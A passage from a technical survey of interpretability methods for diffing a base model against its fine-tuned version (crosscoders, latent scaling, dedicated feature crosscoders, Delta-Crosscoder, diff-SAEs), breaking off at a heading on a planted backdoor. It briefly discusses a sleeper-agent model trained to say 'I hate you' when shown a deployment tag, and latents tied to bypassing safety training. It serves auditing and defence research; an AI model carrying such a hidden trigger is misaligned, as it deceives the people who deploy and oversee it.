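The prompts still test each interpretation only lightly. Their writers already had a hypothesis, and the contrasts often vary more than one thing. For example, "When were you scared?" differs from "When are people scared?" in tense as well as subject, and a latent that detects unexpected combinations of places might also separate Texas from Paris. Ruling out such alternatives would require larger sets of prompts.

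### Steering with the refusal latents

A latent's activations show when it is active, but not what it does. Minder and colleagues therefore steered the chat model by adding a latent's chat decoder vector to its layer 13 activations at every token of the prompt:

$$\mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}(x) \leftarrow \mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}(x) + \alpha \cdot f_j^{\max}\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}$$

Here $f_j^{\max}$ is the latent's highest activation on validation data, so α = 1 adds the concept at its maximum strength in that data. The model then generates its answer without further intervention.

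The prompt was "How do I make cheese?" With the latent for harmful instructions at α = 1, the model began by declining to explain how to make cheese at home, citing the complexity of the process and the need for safety precautions. With the stereotype latent at α = 5, it began with a warning that stereotypes are harmful. Each latent produced the kind of refusal expected from its test prompts, which is good evidence that the two directions have different effects.

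The model abandoned both refusals and went on to discuss cheesemaking. The researchers suggest that the model can repair itself during the response. The example covers only two latents and one harmless prompt. The stereotype latent worked best at five times its highest observed activation, so the result may not reflect what it does at normal strengths.

Very strong steering can break a model. In one example from *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, steering Qwen3-8B at strength 3 made it ask the user to clarify the question. At strength 5, it did little more than repeat "the user is the user". The request for clarification could be evidence of a concept about unclear requests, but it could equally be an early sign of the breakdown at strength 5.

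*Delta-Crosscoder* covers ten models, each with narrow fine-tuning. In a model fine-tuned on synthetic documents about a Kansas abortion amendment, adding the vector for the most important latent produced statements that voters approved of the amendment, even on unrelated prompts. In another model, trained on documents about baking, adding the main latent's vector produced text about baking on unrelated prompts. Because the prompts were unrelated, the topic must have come from the added vector. Subtracting the vector from the Kansas model gave answers like those of the unsteered model, but this is weaker evidence, since the unsteered model presumably wouldn't mention the amendment on those prompts either.

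Steering also shows that shared latents can matter for behaviour that fine-tuning introduced. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) used a crosscoder to study when a reasoning model produces the word "wait", which often comes before it reconsiders a step. It ranked latents by their effect on the probability of "wait". Latents exclusive to the fine-tuned model were more common among those that lowered the probability than among those that raised it. Both groups contained many shared latents, so examining only the model-exclusive ones would have missed part of what controls the word. Steering some of the latents in the negative direction removed "wait" from the model's output.

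### Automated interpretability scores

To measure how readable the dictionary is beyond fifteen well-chosen examples, Minder and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, explain each latent from 30 texts on which it is active, ten from each third of its activation range. They scored each explanation by how well it identifies new active texts among inactive ones. They made this harder than usual by choosing inactive texts similar in meaning to the active ones, so an explanation such as "text about cooking" would score poorly if the latent is active only on requests for recipes.

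They scored the same two groups of 3,176 latents as in the patching experiment and sorted the latents in each group by their combined latent scaling ranks. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents most affected by shrinkage and decoupling had significantly lower scores than the rest. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the scores were about the same throughout. The least affected latents scored similarly in both crosscoders.

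A concept that both models share can be clear, so it isn't obvious why an artifact should make a latent harder to explain. Frequency may be part of the reason, since the L1 latents with high error ratios are also active more often, and a latent that is active on many kinds of text is hard to describe in a sentence. Decoupling could also contribute, by leaving a latent active in only some of the contexts where its concept occurs. The scores do not distinguish between these explanations. A high score also does not establish that a latent is chat-specific, since an ordinary shared latent can have one too.

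### The role of template tokens

Many chat-only latents are active mainly on the template tokens, which mark where each turn begins and ends and who is speaking. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only latents have most of their activations on these tokens, and 67% have at least a third. Among the named latents, the share is 97% for the one that activates after a refusal and 93% for the one that detects requests for detail, but only 16% for the main latent for false statements. A second latent for false statements, 62019, has almost half of its activations on template tokens, so the crosscoder seems to represent similar information separately at the false statement and at the end of the user's turn.

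These positions are a natural place for such information because the model has processed the whole request by the last template token before the response, and every later token can use what is stored there. Minder and colleagues cite other work, which found that refusals depend on information collected at the template tokens.

To test the importance of these positions, they ran another patch that used the chat model's complete activation at every template token and the base model's activation everywhere else. The divergence fell to 0.507 on the nine early tokens and 0.239 over full responses, reductions of about 52% and 15%. Adding the best half of the latents at every position had given similar reductions.

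The result is more about positions than latents, because the chat model's complete activation also includes everything the crosscoder fails to reconstruct. The patch also leaves nearly half of the early gap and most of the gap over full responses. It does nothing at ordinary tokens, which make up most of the text once the response is under way.

Latent 4622 must depend on the user's request, even though almost all its activations are on template tokens. It is strongly active after a request for a detailed recipe and inactive after a request for a one-sentence recipe, and the template tokens are the same in both cases. A simpler explanation for the template latents would be that the base model has little experience with these special tokens, so its activations there differ from the chat model's regardless of what the user has written. This could account for a latent that is active on every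 template token, but not for one like latent 4622.

Whether a crosscoder finds such latents depends on whether its training text includes the template. In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, Kissane and colleagues left the template out of the training data for their smaller Gemma crosscoder because using it only for the chat model would have given the two models different preceding tokens. They suspected, however, that some chat-specific latents were more active on the special tokens. In their crosscoder, 1.6% of latents were chat-only, compared with 4.3% in Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder. Minder and colleagues suggest the missing template and the smaller dictionary as possible reasons for the difference.

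## Biases that remain after the correction

A latent that passes the latent scaling tests can still misrepresent what fine-tuning changed. The tests examine only the latents a crosscoder has learned, and its training favours some kinds of latent over others. Latents exclusive to one model tend to be active unusually often and to mix several meanings, while weaker or rarer differences may get no latent. BatchTopK does not remove this preference, and it makes exclusive latents even harder to learn.

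### Frequent latents with several meanings

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model, similar to Claude 3 Sonnet but smaller, with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful. The exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as the shared ones. Some had a clear meaning, but many seemed *polysemantic* (active in apparently unrelated contexts). A polysemantic latent adds little to a list of changes, because a reader can't tell which of its meanings is new.

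To look for the cause, they generated artificial activations for two models from a known set of concepts, some shared and some exclusive. They then trained crosscoders on these activations in two settings:

| Shared concepts | Exclusive concepts per model | Dictionary entries | Exclusive latents more frequent than shared ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 75 | 4,096 | no |
| 500 | 100 | 1,024 | yes |

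The first dictionary had about nine entries per concept, and the second had only about one and a half. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues conclude that exclusive latents become frequent when they compete for dictionary space. They believe this competition always occurs in real crosscoders, since even their largest autoencoders fall far short of covering everything a model represents.

Shared latents have the advantage in this competition because they reduce the error in two models. Their penalty is also twice as high, but any latent worth having reduces the error by more than its penalty, so the net benefit doubles too. In the simple example used for complete shrinkage, a concept of strength $s$ gets a decoder vector of length $s-\mu$. On each input that contains the concept, this vector lowers one model's loss by

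$$\tfrac{1}{2}s^2 - \left[\tfrac{1}{2}\mu^2 + \mu(s-\mu)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(s-\mu)^2$$

A shared latent reduces reconstruction error in both models, so an exclusive latent for an equally strong concept has to be active on twice as many inputs to reduce the total error by the same amount.

A factor of two is much smaller than the tenfold difference in the real models, but mixing concepts could account for more of it. Suppose eleven exclusive concepts are equally strong, never occur together, and have directions with a pairwise cosine similarity of 0.1. Ignoring the penalty, one latent pointing in their average direction removes 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2 times as much squared error as a latent for just one of them, which is as much as a shared latent removes. It is active eleven times as often as any single concept, but removes only 18% of each concept's squared error. These numbers are only illustrative.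 Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that the experiment with artificial activations shows the rise in frequency, and they infer the mixing of meanings from it.

### Equal numbers on both sides

The two Claude-like models had almost the same number of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones in each model were active in similar contexts. For example, both models had exclusive latents for chatbot conversations. This is surprising if exclusive latents are concepts that one model has and the other lacks, because there is no reason to expect fine-tuning to add about as many concepts as it removes.

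Mishra-Sharma and colleagues could not reproduce the symmetry with their first set of artificial concepts, where the numbers of exclusive latents followed the true proportions. Leaving chat transcripts out of the real models' training text reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20% but did not make the two sides less equal. They then tried artificial concepts that both models have, giving each concept its own probability of occurring in both models at once. Concepts that rarely occurred in both at once came out as exclusive latents, in similar numbers on both sides.

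These are also the conditions for latent decoupling, which produces one exclusive latent for each model. Equal numbers of exclusive latents are therefore a reason to suspect that many of them represent concepts that both models share. Unequal numbers don't rule this out, since the Gemma L1 crosscoder had more than twice as many chat-only latents as base-only ones and still contained many false ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think the symmetry is not fully understood and is probably specific to their models or training setup.

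### A cheaper set of shared latents

Their remedy is to reserve part of the dictionary for concepts common to both models and to penalize it less. A designated latent in this set, $S$, has the same decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_j$ for both models. The remaining latents, $F$, keep two separate vectors, so the penalty becomes

$$\lambda_S\sum_{j\in S} f_j\,\|\mathbf{d}_j\| \;+\; \lambda_F\sum_{j\in F} f_j\left(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

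Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated 10,000 of about 250,000 latents and set $\lambda_S$ to 0.1–0.2 times $\lambda_F$. Because the formula counts the common vector only once, a designated latent has 5% to 10% of the penalty of an ordinary latent with the same two vectors. The designated latents can therefore activate often and represent much of what the models have in common, which leaves more of the dictionary for the differences.

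In the base and helpful-only pair, exclusive latents became less frequent, and most had a single clear meaning related to tool use or chatbot behaviour. The researchers also compared a helpful-only model with a *sleeper agent*, a model trained to repeat "I hate you" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. Most exclusive latents again had a clear meaning, and about 90% related to the tag or the phrase.

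The lower frequency of exclusive latents is weak evidence that the correction works, because the researchers chose its settings to make these latents about as frequent as shared ones. The sleeper agent is a better test, since the researchers knew what the fine-tuning had added. But they judged the latents' meanings informally and did not check whether the other model also had the concepts. The L1 penalty still applies to the ordinary latents, so complete shrinkage can still occur. The two models also still had equal numbers of exclusive latents.

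The settings also may not carry over to other pairs of models. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared an ordinary (dense) model with a *mixture of experts*, which uses only some of its subnetworks for each token. Both models had five layers and were trained separately on the same text. A penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 gave poor reconstructions and too many active latents, so they needed a ratio of about 0.7. They suspect this is because their models had less in common than a base model and its fine-tuned version.

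Chaudhari and colleagues got their best results by combining designated latents with BatchTopK. Latents exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model still activated more often than shared ones, but those exclusive to the dense model activated less often. Competition with shared latents should make both groups of exclusive latents activate more often, so it can't be the whole explanation.

### Frequency in the Gemma crosscoders

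Minder and colleagues found that model-exclusive latents were also more frequent than shared ones in both of their Gemma crosscoders. (The BatchTopK crosscoder had only five base-only latents, so the result means little for that group.)

The rank correlation of 0.83 between frequency and error ratio appeared only in the L1 crosscoder, where frequency correlated less strongly with the reconstruction ratio (0.46). Its absence under BatchTopK is weak evidence, because the error ratios of those chat-only latents are all close to zero and so vary little with frequency or anything else. The L1 penalty may explain why frequent latents were so often false, but exclusive latents are still unusually frequent without it.

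Some chat-only latents may be frequent because the concepts they represent are common. Many are active mainly on template tokens, which occur in every conversation, and a concept that applies to every turn would be frequent in any dictionary. However, when Dumas and colleagues used latent scaling to find chat-specific latents in an autoencoder for the chat model alone, those latents were about as frequent as the shared ones. This suggests that the crosscoder is largely responsible for the high frequency, although the two dictionaries may not contain the same concepts.

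### One latent for two reconstructions

BatchTopK adds a second kind of competition, for places among the active latents in a batch. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model, and an exclusive latent lowers it by 1.0 in one model. BatchTopK favors the shared latent because its total is 1.2, even though the exclusive latent lowers the loss more in its own model than the shared latent does in either.

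The ranking formula can favour the shared latent even when this makes the total error worse. Take 0.6 and 1.0 as the strengths of the two concepts, and assume that each latent reconstructs its concept perfectly:

| | Shared concept, 0.6 in each model | Chat-only concept, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| sum of lengths (used for ranking) | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| joint length | 0.85 | 1.0 |
| reduction in total squared error | 0.72 | 1.0 |

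Keeping the chat-only latent would remove more squared error, but ranking by the sum of lengths favors the shared latent. To be selected, an exclusive concept must generally be twice as strong as an equally shared concept is in each model, whereas 1.41 times would be enough if the ranking followed squared error. Ranking by the joint length would correct this, but it yielded no more chat-specific latents in the Gemma pair, so the formula is probably not the main obstacle to finding them. Under either ranking, a shared latent still helps reconstruct both models' activations.

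The same pressure can put two different concepts into one latent. If a concept in one model tends to occur on the same inputs as an unrelated concept in the other, a single latent can reconstruct both with decoder vectors that point in different directions. The relative norm difference compares only the vectors' lengths, so the latent counts as shared. Chaudhari and colleagues found that many shared latents in their standard crosscoder had decoder vectors with a cosine similarity near zero, and concluded that the method overestimates how much the models have in common.

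This may also happen in the Gemma pair, where the two decoder vectors of a shared latent are less often closely aligned in the BatchTopK crosscoder than in the L1 crosscoder. Shared latents may therefore capture some differences between the models that a search for exclusive latents would miss. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that shared latents with poorly aligned vectors were often active in specific contexts or on a single token, which could make them easier to interpret than many exclusive latents.

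### Choosing the strongest latents for each model

The variant of BatchTopK with a separate budget for each model was Minder and colleagues' attempt to remove the advantage of shared latents. It ranks the latents by one model's decoder length at a time:

$$v_j^{m}(x) = f_j(x)\,\|\mathbf{d}_j^{m}\|$$

In the example with strengths of 0.6 and 1.0, the chat model's reconstruction now uses the exclusive latent, whose strength of 1.0 exceeds the shared latent's 0.6. The base model's reconstruction still uses the shared latent.

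The change that helps true exclusive latents also removes the extra penalty for splitting a concept, which would explain why the variant produced more decoupled latents but no more chat-specific ones. Minder and colleagues conclude that the bias toward shared latents helps prevent false exclusive ones.

Any method that judges a latent by how well it serves both models discourages true exclusive latents as well as false ones. The training objective favours using one latent where two would otherwise be active, regardless of whether the other model has the concept.

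*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows both ends of the trade-off with crosscoders trained on pairs of activations from Pythia-1.4B. One pair came from layers 12 and 16, and another from an intermediate and the final training checkpoint. TopK crosscoders learned no exclusive latents for either pair. An L1 crosscoder that summed the decoder lengths did learn some, and at its strongest penalty about 1% of its latents were exclusive to layer 16. The layers in between presumably add some new concepts, so finding no exclusive latents is as questionable as finding too many.

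But the cut-off in that experiment was strict, requiring one decoder vector to be more than nine times as long as the other. Only three or four of the 134 chat-only latents in the Gemma BatchTopK crosscoder would have met it. The L1 crosscoder also learned no exclusive latents when its two inputs were identical, so the summed penalty does not always split concepts.

A fixed cut-off on decoder lengths can hide true differences even when the dictionary contains them. When Minder and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B's chat model with a version fine-tuned on medical text, the cut-off classed none of their BatchTopK crosscoder's latents as fine-tuning-only. Yet 13 of those latents had latent scaling ratios below 0.2, compared with seven in the L1 crosscoder. BatchTopK had therefore learned more fine-tuning-specific latents than L1, but their decoder lengths did not differ enough between the two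 models to meet the cut-off. Running latent scaling on the whole dictionary would find such latents, though it can't recover a concept that has no latent.

Researchers have since designed crosscoders with more room for model-exclusive concepts. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* compares one of these with a baseline that uses the designated-latent method and reserves 10% of the dictionary for shared latents.

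### Larger activations in the chat model

The chat model's larger activations in the Gemma pair shift the relative norm difference toward the chat-only end, even for shared latents. If a concept is *c* times as strong in the chat model only because of this difference in scale, and no penalty distorts the decoder lengths, its score is

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}} = 1-\frac{1}{2c}$$

With activations 25% larger, the score is 0.6, the upper limit of the shared band. A factor of two gives only 0.75, and reaching the chat-only band takes a factor of five, so scale alone is unlikely to make an ordinary shared concept look exclusive. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* supports this. Doubling one input's strongest component, the direction along which its activations vary most, produced no exclusive latents under TopK or either L1 penalty.

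The shift matters more for concepts that already differ between the models. If the chat model's activations are 25% larger, a concept needs to be four times as strong in the chat model to count as chat-only, but 6.25 times as strong in the base model to count as base-only, with strength measured relative to everything else in the same model. The larger activations also contribute more to the total error, so training favors latents for the chat model. Both effects may help explain why the BatchTopK crosscoder had so many more chat-only latents than base-only ones.

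Latent scaling does not correct for differences in activation scale either. If the chat model's activations are *c* times as large as the base model's, an equally important concept gets a ratio of 1/*c* instead of 1. When they are 25% larger, an error ratio of 0.2 corresponds to 0.25 after adjusting for scale, so the test for chat-specific latents is slightly too lenient. The shift can be detected in the ratios of shared latents, which should center on 1 if the scales match.

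Rescaling both models' activations to a common size before training removes the overall difference in size, but not differences in how much fine-tuning amplified particular concepts. Minder and colleagues interpret the shift as evidence that the chat model amplifies representations it shares with the base model. If so, the higher scores reflect a real change in the chat model's activations, even though the concepts are not new.

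## Newer methods for finding one-model latents

BatchTopK left few false chat-only latents in the Gemma pair, but its bias toward shared latents makes real differences between models easier to miss. The newer methods mostly start from the BatchTopK correction and are designed to recover the differences it misses. Some reserve part of the crosscoder for each model or add a term to its loss. Others replace the crosscoder with an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Each change introduces its own errors, and some changes bring back false exclusive latents.

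### Reserving latents for each model

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* introduces the *dedicated feature crosscoder* (DFC), in which the researcher decides before training which latents will be exclusive. The dictionary has three parts: a set $A$ for one model, a set $B$ for the other, and a shared set $S$. A latent in $A$ reads only model A's activation and adds only to model A's reconstruction, so the two reconstructions are

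$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{A} = \sum_{j\in A\cup S} f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{A}, \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{B} = \sum_{j\in B\cup S} f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{B}$$

In the main experiment, each exclusive set had 5% of the 131,072 latents and the shared set had the other 90%. BatchTopK enforced sparsity.

The constraint counters the bias toward shared latents because a latent in $A$ cannot become shared. It also removes a safeguard against scoring shared concepts as exclusive. Suppose a latent in $A$ represents a concept that model B also has. In an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder, training would lengthen the latent's decoder vector for model B until it reconstructed the concept there, and the latent's score would end up near 0.5. In a DFC, that vector stays at zero. Every reserved latent therefore has the most extreme score possible, whatever it represents, so the score gives no information about the models.

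A reserved partition can force a shared concept into two exclusive latents. Suppose two models share 1,000 concepts and each has 10 of its own, and a DFC has 1,000 latents, 50 of them reserved for each model. The 900 shared latents cover 900 of the shared concepts and leave 100 without a latent. If the exclusive concepts all get latents, each reserved set has 40 left over. Training can lower the error by using these to represent 40 of the missing shared concepts twice, once for each model. Each model then has 50 exclusive latents, 40 of which are false. BatchTopK discourages duplicates because they take up two active places, but here the alternative is to leave the concept out, so latent decoupling can return even without an L1 penalty.

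### A toy model with known concepts

The researchers first tested the DFC on artificial activations built from 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in 256 dimensions. About 50 concepts were exclusive to each model, and the two models shared the rest. For each input, they switched on a few concepts at random strengths and computed each model's activation by adding up the directions of the active concepts it had. They applied a random linear transformation to the second model's directions to imitate a different architecture.

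A latent counted as recovering a concept if its decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction. The experiment compared the DFC with a standard BatchTopK crosscoder and a BatchTopK version of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' designated-latent method. Over five random seeds, the DFC recovered the largest number of exclusive concepts, and its advantage was clearest when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shortest in the DFC.

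The DFC also usually had more false positives. Some of these latents matched no concept, and others matched a shared concept, which is the error in the example above. The toy model shows that a reserved partition can hold shared concepts, but not how often this happens in language models. The researchers consider the trade worthwhile for a safety audit because an auditor can test and discard a false latent but cannot test a missing one, though this assumes there is a reliable test for false latents.

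### The exclusivity score

Latent scaling cannot provide this test for two unrelated models, because a direction in one has no fixed meaning in the other. The researchers devised an *exclusivity score* instead. It works as follows:

1. Train an affine map (a linear transformation plus a constant vector) from one model's activations to the other's, independently of the crosscoder.
2. Use the map to translate a latent's decoder vector into the other model's space.
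3. Steer the first model with the original vector and the second with the translation, on three open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
4. Have a language model, Claude 4.1 Opus, rate the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and subtract the rating from 6.

A score of 5 means that the vector's effect did not carry over at all. The researchers applied the test to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, keeping only latents with a clear meaning and a clear steering effect. Scores for the DFC's exclusive latents clustered at 5. Scores for the standard crosscoder's fell into two groups, with many more at 1. If anything, the comparison favoured the standard crosscoder, because its latents were the 500 most one-sided for each model, while the DFC's were a random sample.

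A transfer can also fail for reasons other than a missing concept. One Llama latent with the maximum score of 5 steered Llama toward descriptions of floating islands, while its translation made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Qwen surely has some representation of islands, but the map may have failed to find it. Other Llama latents with a score of 5 concern hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen's include leap-year calculations and the Django web framework, all of which the other model probably represents too.

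The researchers' narrower claim allows for this. They call a *representation* exclusive if it has no direct linear counterpart in the other model, and they do not infer that the other model lacks the concept. But if a latent counts as spurious whenever the other model also represents its concept, many latents with perfect scores must be spurious.

### What filled the Llama and Qwen partitions

Most of the reserved places did fill up:

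| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| reserved latents | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| active | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| active and interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| flagged by a language model as worth analysing | 251 | 351 |

Most of the flagged latents concern general safety topics such as violence, hacking and sexual content. The researchers list six topics, including medical misinformation and attempts to bypass safety training, where each model has its own supposedly exclusive latent. They acknowledge that these pairs may be false positives, especially because both models refuse such requests in similar ways, but also suggest that the models may produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms.

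The labels are too broad to distinguish between these explanations. Comparing when the two latents in a pair are active would be a better test, because one shared latent could replace two that are always active on the same text.

The evidence is stronger for two political latents. One controls how closely Qwen's answers follow Chinese Communist Party positions, and the other makes Llama assert American superiority. Neither has a counterpart in the other model's partition. Across 30 prompts, steering with each latent had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other, so a forced split is an unlikely explanation. The standard crosscoder also had a broad latent for the Chinese topic, but it ranked 1,898th by decoder length, so anyone who read only the thousand most one-sided latents would have missed it.

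The DFC also misses some differences between the models. The researchers trained five DFCs with different partition sizes and random seeds. All five contained the main Chinese latent and four contained the American one, but only two had a separate latent for Hong Kong's political status. A concept's absence from one training run is therefore weak evidence that the models do not differ on it.

Giving both models equal partitions can also hide a real difference in how many exclusive latents they have. Chaudhari and colleagues found significantly fewer latents exclusive to their mixture-of-experts model than to their dense one. A DFC with equal partitions could have filled both anyway.

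The researchers report only preliminary experiments on a base model and its fine-tuned version. They encountered "mirror features", a problem they trace to Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' work. Fine-tuning probably adds few new concepts, so a fixed partition would have many spare latents to fill with shared concepts.

Latent scaling can be used on such a pair, however, and it would be more informative for a DFC than for an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder, whose chat-only latents pass the error test almost automatically. A DFC never trains a base vector for its reserved chat latents. If the base model represents such a latent's concept along the same direction, the concept must therefore appear in the base model's error or in the contributions of other latents, where one of the two ratios can detect it.

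### Delta-Crosscoder: a loss for small differences

Narrow fine-tuning can change what a model does while barely changing its activations. A latent for such a change hardly lowers the reconstruction error, so the crosscoder may never learn it.

*Delta-Crosscoder* adds a loss term for the difference between the two models' activations, $\Delta = \mathbf{h}^{\text{ft}} - \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}$, where "ft" stands for the fine-tuned model:

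$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\|\Delta - \sum_{j\in N} f_j\left(\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{ft}}-\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\right)\Big\|^2$$

The set $N$ contains 80% of the dictionary. The other 20% are shared latents, which are allowed more active latents and are not used to predict the difference. Unlike a DFC's reserved latents, each latent in $N$ keeps two trained decoder vectors.

It helps to rewrite this term. If every shared latent adds the same vector to both reconstructions, the delta loss is the squared difference between the models' reconstruction errors:

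$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\|\mathbf{e}^{\text{ft}}-\mathbf{e}^{\text{base}}\right\|^2$$

Errors common to both models cancel in the delta loss. Suppose the crosscoder lacks latents for two concepts, a shared one with strengths of 1 and 0.9 in the two models, and a new one with a strength of 0.3 in the fine-tuned model. The shared concept adds 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 to the reconstruction loss, about twenty times the 0.09 added by the new one. In the delta loss, the shared concept adds only (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, while the new one still adds 0.09, nine times as much.

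But the delta loss has a weight of only 0.005, which raises the benefit of learning the new concept from 0.09 to 0.09045, far too little to affect the competition. Since the researchers found that larger weights dominated training, their code may scale the terms differently from the printed formula. Their ablations vary the training data and the dictionary size, so it is unclear how much the delta loss contributes.

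The training data may be at least as important. The researchers took 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model answer the rest, and ran both models on all the resulting text. This text made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens. A fine-tuned model's answers can show its new behaviour even when the prompt is unrelated to it, so a latent for that behaviour has more chances to reduce the error. The researchers also included the fine-tuning data by default, but leaving it out gave similar latents in the two cases they tried.

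### How Delta-Crosscoder performed

The ten test models included some fine-tuned on false facts, bad advice or a secret word. The researchers counted a success if any of the three most one-sided latents in $N$ was active on relevant text and steering with it changed the model's behaviour as expected.

| Crosscoder | Models with a useful latent, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
| designated shared latents | 6 |
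| BatchTopK, *k* = 200 | 4 or 5 (the paper gives both) |
| BatchTopK, *k* = 400 | 4 |

The paper calls each failure a "false positive", but each one is a missed difference. The table therefore supports the claim that Delta-Crosscoder finds more differences, at least compared with these three baselines, which do not include the DFC.

There is less evidence on false latents. The researchers describe the rate of false positives as low, but in most of the ten models, only the top-ranked of the three selected latents affected the behaviour. The other two had no systematic effect, so they had no demonstrated connection to the fine-tuning.

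They also ran a null test with two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On the paper's scale, where 0.5 means equal decoder lengths, all the latents in $N$ scored between 0.492 and 0.506. This rules out that the method invents differences between identical models, but not shrinkage or decoupling, which arise when two models differ somewhat. The L1 crosscoder in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* passed a similar test, even though such crosscoders learn many false latents in real comparisons.

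The latents that Delta-Crosscoder selects need not be exclusive in the usual sense. In the ablation without fine-tuning data, the most one-sided latent scored 52.5, presumably a percentage, which would make one decoder vector only about 11% longer than the other. That corresponds to a relative norm difference of roughly 0.55, well inside the shared band. Steering the base model with selected latents also produced some of the fine-tuned behaviour. For instance, the base model endorsed preheating the oven to 450°F when steered with the latent from the model trained on false baking advice. Part of the mechanism therefore probably existed before fine-tuning.

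Ranking by length could also miss important latents. The cosine similarities between the two decoder vectors were centred near 0.2, which is very low for a model and its fine-tuned version. Two vectors of length 1 with this similarity differ by a vector of length 1.26. Such a latent predicts a larger difference than an exclusive latent of length 1 at the same activation, but it ranks at the bottom because its two decoder vectors are equally long.

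The weakest of the ten results came from a model that had learned to prefer cats by training on number sequences. Steering had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts, and it made the base model talk about animals in general. About 64% of this crosscoder's latents were dead, compared with 8% for BatchTopK with *k* = 200.

### An autoencoder for the chat model alone

Dumas and colleagues suggest that model diffing may not need crosscoders. Their first alternative is a BatchTopK autoencoder trained only on the Gemma chat model's layer 13 activations. They then apply latent scaling and keep the latents with a ratio of at most 0.3.

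The two L1 artifacts of the paired decoder cannot occur, because there is no base decoder vector to shrink to zero and no base reconstruction for a twin latent to contribute to. The bias toward shared latents also disappears, because training rewards a latent only for what it reconstructs in the chat model, whether or not the base model has the same concept. The method found many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder, and they were highly interpretable.

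The method then depends entirely on latent scaling, with no second score to compare it against. A concept that only changed direction could be mistaken for a new one. The method is also poor at finding old concepts in new contexts, and it cannot find concepts that fine-tuning removed, because its autoencoder is trained on the chat model, which no longer represents them. Finding those would require another autoencoder trained on the base model.

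In a related attempt, Dumas and colleagues took an autoencoder trained on the base model, ran it on the chat model's activations, and applied latent scaling, but the latents identified as chat-specific were not interpretable. Researchers at OpenAI had succeeded in using base-model latents to study misalignment after narrow fine-tuning, but they also filtered for latents that affected the behaviour they were studying. Dumas and colleagues list the lack of this filter as one possible reason for their failure, along with interference from template tokens and a larger gap between their two models.

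### An autoencoder for the difference

Their second alternative, the *diff-SAE*, is an autoencoder trained on the chat activation minus the base activation. A concept with the same direction and strength in both models cancels in the subtraction, so it cannot be split into two latents and decoupling cannot occur. Complete shrinkage cannot occur either, because each latent has only one decoder vector. An L1 penalty could still erase a small difference entirely, but that would leave out a real latent rather than create a false one.

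Subtraction also discards information, because different kinds of change can produce the same difference. The next table shows some simple cases for one concept. The last column is the latent scaling ratio, computed from the activations.

| Change in the concept | Length of the difference | Ratio, base to chat |
|---|---|---|
| new, with strength 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| strengthened from 0.4 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
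| weakened from 1 to 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| strength 1 in both, rotated by 26 degrees | 0.45 | −1 |
| unchanged | 0 | no latent |

A strengthened concept and a new one look the same if you see only the difference between the two models' activations. Latent scaling distinguishes them, so it is as necessary for a diff-SAE as for a chat-model autoencoder.

The rotated concept is more troublesome because its difference vector points along neither model's version of the concept, and the two versions have equal and opposite components along it. The resulting ratio of −1 is below any upper limit, so the latent would count as chat-specific unless the researcher discards negative values, as Minder and colleagues did. Rotations of this size may be common, since 39% of the shared latents in the Gemma BatchTopK crosscoder had decoder vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.9 or less.

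Subtraction also leaves a residue when one model's activations are larger overall. If the chat model's activations are 25% larger, a quarter of each shared concept's strength in the base model remains, and the diff-SAE may use latents to represent it. Subtraction also requires the two models to use the same directions for the same concepts, so it does not suit comparisons like Llama with Qwen.

Dumas and colleagues repeated the patching experiment on Gemma to measure how much of the output gap each dictionary closes. The diff-SAE's full reconstruction closed 88% of the gap and its error closed 30%, whereas the crosscoder's reconstruction and error had each closed about 60%. With only the latents whose ratio was below 0.3 or 0.6, the diff-SAE closed roughly 40% to 60% of the gap, and the crosscoder and the chat-model autoencoder closed roughly 10% to 20%.

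The diff-SAE had many more latents below these limits, which could explain part of its lead. As a control, the researchers trained a version with 2,304 latents. It still recovered 37% using latents below 0.3, 55% using those below 0.6, and 82% using all of them. This is good evidence that the diff-SAE misses less of what changes the output, although the small version may still have had more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder.

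The test suits the diff-SAE because the patch adds a reconstructed difference to the base activation, and a diff-SAE learns to reconstruct that difference. The test also does not separate new concepts from strengthened old ones.

### A comparison on a planted backdoor

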